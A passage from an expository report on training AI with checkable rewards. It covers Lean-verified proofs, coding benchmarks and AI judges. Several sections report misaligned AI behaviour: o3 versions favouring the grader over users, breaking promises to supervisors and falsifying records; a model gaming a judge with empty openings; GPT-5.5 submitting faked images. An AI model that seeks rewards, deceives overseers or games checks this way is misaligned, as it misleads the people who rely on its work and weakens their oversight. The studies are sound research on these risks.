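A score with many possible values also avoids the empty groups that occur when every answer is marked wrong. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, for example, two constructions that fall short of the record usually have different scores, so training can favour the better one.

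Ordinary reinforcement learning would still raise the average score, but a search aims for the best single result. Suppose one strategy always scores 0.9, while another scores 1.0 in one attempt out of 100 and 0.5 in the rest. The first has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.505, but in 1,000 attempts the second will almost certainly score 1.0 at least once. TTT-Discover therefore gives extra weight to the highest-scoring attempts.

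Beck and colleagues compare its result on Erdős's problem with those of systems that leave the model unchanged. A lower bound is better.

| System | Language model | Model changes during the search | Best bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | No | 0.380923 |
| Hill Sampling | Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | No | 0.380898 |
| Hill Sampling | gpt-oss-20b, 20 billion parameters | No | 0.380882 |
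| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b, 120 billion parameters | Yes | 0.380876 |

TTT-Discover has the best result, but it also used by far the largest of the three open models. Replacing Mistral Small with gpt-oss-20b improved Hill Sampling's bound by more than the gap that remains between Hill Sampling and TTT-Discover, so the larger model could account for TTT-Discover's lead.

In Beck and colleagues' circle-packing experiment, the search found better programs when the model's weights were changed randomly than when the model was trained, and better ones still when the weights were left unchanged. Their training method differed from TTT-Discover's, so this is evidence that learning during a search can make the results worse, but not that it always does.

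### Whether a model follows its grader

Training that makes a model better at earning rewards could also change what it aims for. The model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to work out and do whatever is rewarded by its grader, the checker or other model that scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and their co-authors call the second tendency "reward-seeking". As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, both tendencies produce the same answers, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

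Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another; in the other's, the preferences were reversed. The documents only described these preferences and never showed an AI system acting on them.

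The experiment measures how differently the two copies behave. Suppose 80% of the first copy's programs use a certain style when the grader supposedly prefers it, but only 30% of the second copy's programs use it when users supposedly prefer it. The result is a gap of 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The experiment gives the grader and users opposite preferences because a model that learned only that the grader liked a style might reasonably infer that users liked it too and adopt it for their sake.

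The researchers first tested the method on three models they had trained to please graders, users and company leaders respectively. It correctly identified the grader-pleasing and leader-pleasing models on all four coding tests. It identified the user-pleasing model on only one test, and the results of the other three pointed slightly towards the grader, perhaps because that model had learned its role less well. The method is therefore informative but can miss a preference.

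They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. The rise therefore seems specific to the grader, and not just a result of later models responding more to the documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two.

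The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
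|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test run only under that belief would have made the late model look like an improvement. In a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory records, the gap was also much larger late in training.

These results come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not show how the released model behaved. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. This suggests that the effect is not universal, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which part of o3's training mattered.

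### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

AlphaZero offers no precedent for this problem. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network saw only positions from that game, scored by a single fixed rule. It had no information about graders, so it could not learn to work out what a particular grader rewarded. A general language model's training, by contrast, includes text about how developers train AI systems and many tasks with different graders.

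Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses this difference. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

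*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a simple equation for how a trait spreads, borrowed from evolutionary biology:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s).

Here, s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when answers with the trait gain more probability than the rest. Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention the grader, and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share rises to 24%. The share can rise even if mentioning the grader didn't help the model solve anything, as long as the mentions tend to occur in answers that earn rewards for other reasons.

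Varied training can favour reward-seeking because most other useful habits help with only some tasks. A model trained on one kind of programming task can do well by learning what that kind requires, such as handling empty inputs. If the same amount of training covers 1,000 kinds of task, each specialised habit gets much less reinforcement, but working out what the grader will check can earn a reward on all of them. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* found that reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it was very rare at first, provided the training was varied enough. The rarer it was at first, the more varied the training had to be.

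Working out what the user wants is also useful on almost every task, so the same argument could favour a model that does what people intend. The two strategies lead to different behaviour only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, and on those tasks reward-seeking earns more reward. Adding more tasks where the grader rewards what the user wants would not remove this advantage, because a capable reward-seeker would score just as well on them, as Højmark and colleagues point out.

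## Machine-checked proofs as an outcome check

A language model rewarded for correct final answers can reach them through bad reasoning. Lean prevents this in proofs by rejecting any proof with a step that fails. Checking proofs also works for questions whose answers nobody knows. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems with proofs that Lean could check.

Lean can supply the reward during training, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. It can also guide a search by an already trained model, as AlphaEvolve's evaluators do, or confirm a finished proof. Confirming a proof shows that it is correct, but not how the system became able to find it.

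### What Lean checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean treats a statement as a specification of what would count as a proof of it. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in the opposite order. A small program called the kernel checks that the first item returned proves B and the second proves A, and it would reject the proof if the author forgot to swap them. Longer proofs work the same way and can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

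Provers usually build this function indirectly, by giving commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the list of goals that remain to be proved. Suppose the goal is the formula

0 + 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

The induction tactic replaces the original goal with two new ones. The first is to show that the formula holds for n = 0, and the second is to show that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Arithmetic proves the first, and algebra proves the second because n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

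A valid proof is therefore much like a won game. The goals are the position, the tactics are the moves, and Lean enforces the rules. Nobody has to judge whether a tactic was a good idea, and the number of dead ends the prover tried first doesn't matter. Failure is less informative than in chess, though. A lost game is evidence against the moves that led to it, but a failed search may mean that the statement is false, or only that its proof is hard to find.

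Lean's guarantee depends on the kernel having no serious bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner had not yet seen one do so unless asked. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, and there are now 36. A false proof would have to exploit a bug in each checker used on it. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker that has been formally proved, assuming standard set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

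### What Lean does not check

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A plausible attempt to write this in Lean is

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false because ℕ in Lean includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. Lean would reject any attempted proof but accept a one-line disproof, which would not refute Fermat's theorem. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes the mistake.

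The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition. Lean would accept a trivial proof because the statement would make no claim about any number. The proof would be valid, but a false positive for anyone who wanted Fermat's theorem.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. An expert can read the line above in seconds, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. A system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. According to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked all the definitions.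 The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something other than its main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The code for about 38 of the papers does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, so this was not deception, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled. Formal checking would still have been useful for the papers without Lean code, three of which OpenAI retracted because of a sign error.

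### AlphaProof: proofs as a training reward

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest successor to AlphaZero in mathematics. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes the method. A neural network takes the current goals as input, generates candidate tactics and estimates how much work remains. A tree search explores the candidates, and Lean carries out each tactic. When the search finds a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to generate the tactics that led to it.

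Proofs differ from games because one tactic can create several goals, all of which need proofs. *NanoProof* (2026), which describes an open system with a search closely modelled on AlphaProof's, defines the reward for a finished proof as

r = −d,

where d is the depth of the proof, the number of steps along its longest branch. Suppose a tactic splits a goal in two, and one half needs two more steps while the other needs five. The depth is 1 + max(2, 5) = 6, so the reward is −6. Shortening the easier half would not improve it. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof's search accordingly works first on the goal that looks hardest. Chess programs make a similar calculation when they judge a move by the opponent's strongest reply.

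AlphaProof had more human help at the start than AlphaZero did. Its network first trained on general text and code, then learned to imitate the steps in human-written formal proofs from libraries such as Mathlib. As with AlphaStar, this gave it some early successes to build on.

It also needed a supply of problems, because it had no opponent that improved along with it. The developers used a language model to translate informal problems into 80 million formal statements in Lean, according to Nature Asia (2025). Nobody could have checked so many translations, but mistakes did relatively little harm at this stage, because proving or disproving a mistranslated statement is still practice. A translation error matters much more when somebody wants the answer to a particular question.

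### Learning from variants of a hard problem

If every attempt at a problem fails, AlphaProof has no successful proof to learn from. To get around this, it keeps training after it receives the problem. It generates many variants, some of them easier, and runs the same cycle of search and training on them. The network gradually specializes in that kind of problem, and AlphaProof keeps trying the original until it finds a proof.

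The first problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how a variant can help. It asks for every real number α such that, for every positive whole number n,

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. An easier variant might assume that α is a whole number. The rounding then disappears and the sum is αn(n + 1)/2. Dividing by n leaves α(n + 1)/2, which is whole for every n only if α is even. The even numbers turn out to be the answer to the full problem too, so a system that had solved the variant would only have to rule out fractions.

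AlphaProof solved this problem and two others at that Olympiad, including the hardest of the six. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Their combined result was equivalent to a silver medal (Google DeepMind, 2024). People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems.

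This was a long way from surpassing expert mathematicians, and the systems of 2026 are far stronger. But AlphaProof is still the clearest case of AlphaZero's method working in mathematics, because Lean's proof checks trained the network as well as guiding its searches. AlphaProof also took the method a step further by training on variants of the specific problem it had to solve.

### AlphaProof Nexus: proofs as a guide to search

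AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2026, applies Lean to research problems. Its search resembles AlphaEvolve's. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), language model agents edit incomplete proofs, call AlphaProof to fill in smaller gaps, and use Lean to validate the results. A database stores the incomplete proofs, and other agents rate how promising they look. These ratings are judgements, because an unfinished proof has no obvious score. They can misdirect the search but cannot get a false theorem accepted, because Lean checks the finished proof.

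The agents may edit only marked regions of the Lean file. *h1* (2026) explains that one kind of region holds the proof and another lets the agent fill in values in the statement, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. Without such limits, an agent could replace a hard statement with an easier one and prove that one instead.

The system solved nine of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, or 2.5%, and 44 of 492 open conjectures from the *Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, or 9%. Two of the Erdős problems had been open for more than 50 years, as the journalist 张 (2026) reports in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*. The low success rates do not weaken the nine results, but they show that a search with a near-perfect checker still fails most of the time if it rarely generates the right proof.

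According to 张, the simplest version of the system solved the same nine problems but needed more computing power on the harder ones. It relied mainly on a commercial language model and Lean, without the evolutionary search or AlphaProof. A general model can therefore replace much of the specialised machinery. This does not make training on checked results unnecessary, because developers now commonly train general models with verifiable rewards.

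### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function ζ(s), which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

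No mathematician could have read that much code before accepting the result, but the statement was easy to read. Mathlib already contained it, written by people as part of the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition on 1 is there because Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1 that has no mathematical significance. The function has no value there, but Lean requires one.

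The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. The community then put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers, including Lean's own kernel and con-leche, then accepted an exported copy of the proof that could not run hidden code.

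Lean also lets an author add axioms, so a dishonest author could assume the theorem instead of proving it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by listing every axiom the proof used and finding only Lean's three standard ones. A second, independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. The same code proves the generalised hypothesis for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

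Public accounts describe Lean's role after the proof was finished. Claude probably also used Lean's error messages while writing so much working code, but there is no public account of how much Lean's verdicts contributed to its training. The proof therefore shows that a checker can let people trust work far too long for them to read. It is weaker evidence that training like AlphaZero's produced the ability to do that work. Alpöge also helped find the proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

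### Two results about the limits of computation

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition, such as "x or y or not z", involves up to three true-or-false variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, and methods much faster than trying them all were already known. But the hypothesis said that for some fixed c greater than 1, every method would need at least about cⁿ steps on the hardest inputs.

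The refutation is a method that beats every such bound, together with a proof that it does. For example, a method taking 2^√n steps would be fast enough. With 10,000 variables it would need about 10³⁰ steps, whereas even 1.1ⁿ is about 10⁴¹⁴. Such a method would still be too slow to settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether problems like 3-SAT can be solved in time that grows only like a fixed power of n. Testing a program on examples could not have refuted the hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns inputs of every size.

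OpenAI released a Lean-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) records that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's version on 16 October without human input. The Riemann proof involved more human guidance. For both results, the public evidence covers the finished proof and does not describe Lean being used as a training reward.

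The following month, OpenAI settled how quickly the work of multiplying matrices has to grow. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number for which two n×n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^ω steps when n is very large. The schoolbook method gives an exponent of 3, and the best earlier theoretical methods gave about 2.37. OpenAI's AI proved that

ω = 9/4.

Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the necessary work by about 2^2.25, or 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, which would have made the factor 4.

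This result needed two proofs, one that a method achieves 9/4 and one that no method can do better. OpenAI published the method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The paper of 24 November added the second proof, as Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). An evaluator like AlphaEvolve's could have scored the faster method, but only a proof can rule out every better one. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, which is again evidence of how the result was checked, not of how the model learned to find it.

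### Quantum programs that no computer can test

Proof checking is also useful for engineering that nobody can test by running it, such as quantum programs that need a few thousand qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Present quantum computers are too small to run these programs. Simulating n qubits on an ordinary computer generally requires storing 2ⁿ numbers, which for a few thousand qubits is far more than any computer could hold.

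*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean instead. People chose the research directions, wrote formal specifications of what each program had to do, and supervised the work, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026). Teams of Gemini 4 agents then looked for programs that needed fewer resources, sharing findings through wikis and discussing ideas at conferences. The agents used Lean to prove both that a program met its specification and what resources it would need to run.

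| Program | Reduction in cost | Error-corrected qubits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation for laser fusion | 11.8 times | 4,338 instead of 5,650 |
| Simulation of a light-sensitive molecule | 8 times | |
| Simulation of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 2.5 times | 333 instead of 481 |
| Arcsine, a basic building block | 290 times | |

Lean guided this search, as it did in AlphaProof Nexus, but the published descriptions do not describe it as a training reward. AlphaDev's developers had to time their programs on real processors, whereas here Lean can verify the score, which combines the number of qubits and operations. The score is still a proxy because it does not measure time on a real machine. The proofs also cannot show that the older programs were the best available for comparison, so the factor of 290 may partly reflect how little effort had gone into improving the earlier arcsine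 routine.

### Whether a proof is what mathematicians want

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared on 11 September 2026 that AI companies' race to solve famous problems was harming the subject (full text: Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

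They argue that solving problems and understanding the mathematics used to go together. Anyone who solved a famous problem almost always had a new idea, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn it from a textbook. Students also developed their skills by working on problems, even when they failed to solve them. If AI companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems will stop being a good measure of what mathematicians understand. Lean accepts a proof whether it is illuminating or incomprehensible, so it cannot detect this change.

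The most persuasive reply is Gowers (2026), *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration and gives an example that supports it. As a child, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes, but he understood such differences much better when he met them again at school. He objects to the claim that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics. Some mathematicians value understanding mainly as a means to solving problems, while others value solving problems mainly as a means to understanding, and he thinks the subject has benefited from having both.

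This is a good objection to the declaration's account of what mathematicians want. The practical concern remains, because a valid proof alone still doesn't give understanding to a person who wants it. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes another fair criticism, by the mathematician M. Levent Doğan. Long before AI arrived, universities rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they published, so they were already relying on a poor proxy.

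The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released two months later, shows that people can know a result is true well before they understand why, and that AI may help them understand it. Within a day, people knew that the hypothesis was true. By 22 November, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to the argument, but its central inequality still depended on 13 hypotheses that the guide did not prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, reduced the 17 million lines of code to about 76,000. They also released a longer version of about 300,000 lines, written to be easier for people to read.

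## Measurements on work that people must grade

Lean can check every step of a proof, but most paid work has no such checker. Software can be partly checked. Tests can show whether a change to a program works, but its maintainers also want readable code, good documentation and no unnecessary changes. On open-source projects, programmers submit each change as a "pull request", and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main code. Researchers can therefore compare test results with maintainers' judgments of the same change.

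### Passing tests and being fit to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review of AI-written code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the pull requests and judged none of them ready to merge. Of the four that had passed every test, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one had a fault in its central function that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a pull request that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took.

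The reviewers in that study were not maintainers, and the study had only four passing changes. In a larger study, METR (2026) paid four maintainers of three projects to review 296 pull requests by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these, so even experts' judgments of useful code are noisy. METR allowed for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose work the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

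Even with this allowance, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge. The models scored 24 points lower on average with the maintainers than on the tests. Some rejections concerned style, but others were for changes that broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, which the tests had wrongly passed. The study is weaker evidence of what a developer could achieve by working with such a model, because each model had only one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

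### Tests that reject good work

METR's larger study used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 Python projects. AI companies had widely used it to measure progress in programming. OpenAI, which created the set, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

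OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task was to improve a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description had left out.

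The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, but its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the set "Flawed". METR's maintainers had also looked for good work that the tests rejected, and found it on only one of 27 problems. Their result is compatible with the audit's, because OpenAI chose problems for the audit that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests should be more common among those.

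The answers had leaked because the problems and their solutions are public and can end up in training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of particular problems or their solutions. A model that has memorized the original solution can pass even an unfair test, because it can use the function name the test requires. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark had been in a model's training data.

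OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault human reviewers chose most often was tests too weak to detect incomplete work.

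### Writing down what maintainers want

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a code change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 open-source projects turned their standards into grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A change scores 0 if it fails any "blocker", a criterion it must meet before a maintainer would merge it. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

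Programs check many of the criteria. They run hidden tests and limit which files the change may touch. They also run the model's own tests on the old code, where those tests should fail, because a test that passes on the buggy code cannot detect the bug. A language model judges readability and style. It can also adapt the hidden tests to a solution that uses different names, which would prevent the `get_annotation` problem.

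In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings several lines long, it used the function for only the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. Ordinary tests miss this fault because the result looks the same to a user today. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go to the file. The maintainer had made this fault a reason to block a submission.

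Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a model fixes a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Models that score similarly under one set of standards can therefore differ widely under stricter ones.

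Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports that the model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest score in its comparison. This probably understates the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. At least 49.1% must have cleared every blocker, because no change can score more than 100%, and many of those changes will have lost marks for quality.

Maintainers do not read each submission, so the benchmark depends on how well the written criteria capture their judgment. To find gaps in the criteria, each task's author tried to pass with bad code, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop them leaking, which also makes them harder for outsiders to check. In *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI gives version 1.1 of the benchmark the verdict "Not enough info".

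### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses human evaluators instead of tests. It contains 240 projects collected from professionals in fields such as animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. Each evaluator accepts the work if it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would pay for it, and the majority decides. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

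Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They therefore asked evaluators for an overall judgment. The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time simply by rejecting nearly everything. However, the researchers re-examined every AI result that the evaluators had accepted.

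Scores then rose quickly. 张 reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In Anthropic's November comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). AI can therefore improve quickly at work that has no exact checker.

The scores do not show which training caused the improvement. Developers train models on human writing, human ratings and checked answers, and the index measures only the combined result. The software around the models changed too. By July, a second agent was inspecting each piece of work as a demanding client would and sending it back for corrections. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. In the 2025 tests, 17.6% of the agents' results had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. An inspecting agent could catch many such faults without a change to the model.

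Comparing AI with professionals also limits what the index can show. A score of 100% would mean that AI had matched these particular professionals, according to evaluators who spent about 11 minutes on each judgment. Evaluators can mark a result as better than the professional's, but only if they can see that it is better. The researchers left out work whose value takes time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. If an AI system wrote a research plan that no expert could assess, there would be no suitable human plan to compare it with and nobody able to judge it.

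### Rubrics and language models as judges

People cannot grade the millions of answers that a training run may produce, so developers look for cheaper substitutes. One is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues calculate the reward in one version of their method as

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

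where w is the weight of a criterion and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. Suppose a question describes chest pain. The rubric might give a weight of 5 to recommending emergency care, 3 to asking about medicines and 2 to using plain language. An answer that does everything except ask about medicines would earn 7/10.

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. In their best version, a language model judged each answer against the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher than one whose judge had no rubric. The gain is relative, so it would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. HealthBench also uses a language model to grade answers, with rubrics that doctors wrote. The experiment is therefore good evidence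 that a model can learn to satisfy rubrics for questions it has not seen, but weaker evidence that its advice would help patients more.

Work can also score high on a rubric and still be unfinished. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on their research institute's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. The two best models averaged 65% on the rubrics. A person might still have to redo much of the work if the missing 35% included something essential.

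Judges can make much cruder mistakes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave language models a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response was right. Several leading models often accepted a response that contained only a colon, or only an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". In one training run, a model learned to write little more than such openings because the judge rewarded them. The researchers largely fixed this by training a judge on thousands of empty openings marked as wrong. Like KataGo's defences, this training may not protect against new tricks.

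An AI judge that works well on today's models may fail on better ones. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, tested whether AI judges could replace its human evaluators. It calibrated the judges on older models, then applied them to newer ones. According to 张, the judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly 3 and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 2.5. Human evaluators had accepted 6.3% and 8.3% of these models' work, so the judges' figures would have been around 19% and 21%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model itself could tell they were fake.

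This is a serious problem for training, which is meant to produce better models than those the developer tested the judge on. Guo and colleagues ran into a version of it when training DeepSeek-R1. In the last stage of training, they used reward models, which predict human preferences, for general requests, but only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. When they trained for longer this way, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

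### Whether skill at checked tasks carries over

Developers would need judges less if training on mathematics and code also improved other work. Scores from the stages of DeepSeek-R1's training, all in percentages, give some idea of how large this effect can be. AIME is the mathematics competition described earlier. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard consist of open-ended requests, and a language model judges the answers against another model's.

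| Latest stage of training | AIME | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, mainly on checked answers | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| More examples, including general writing | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkers and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

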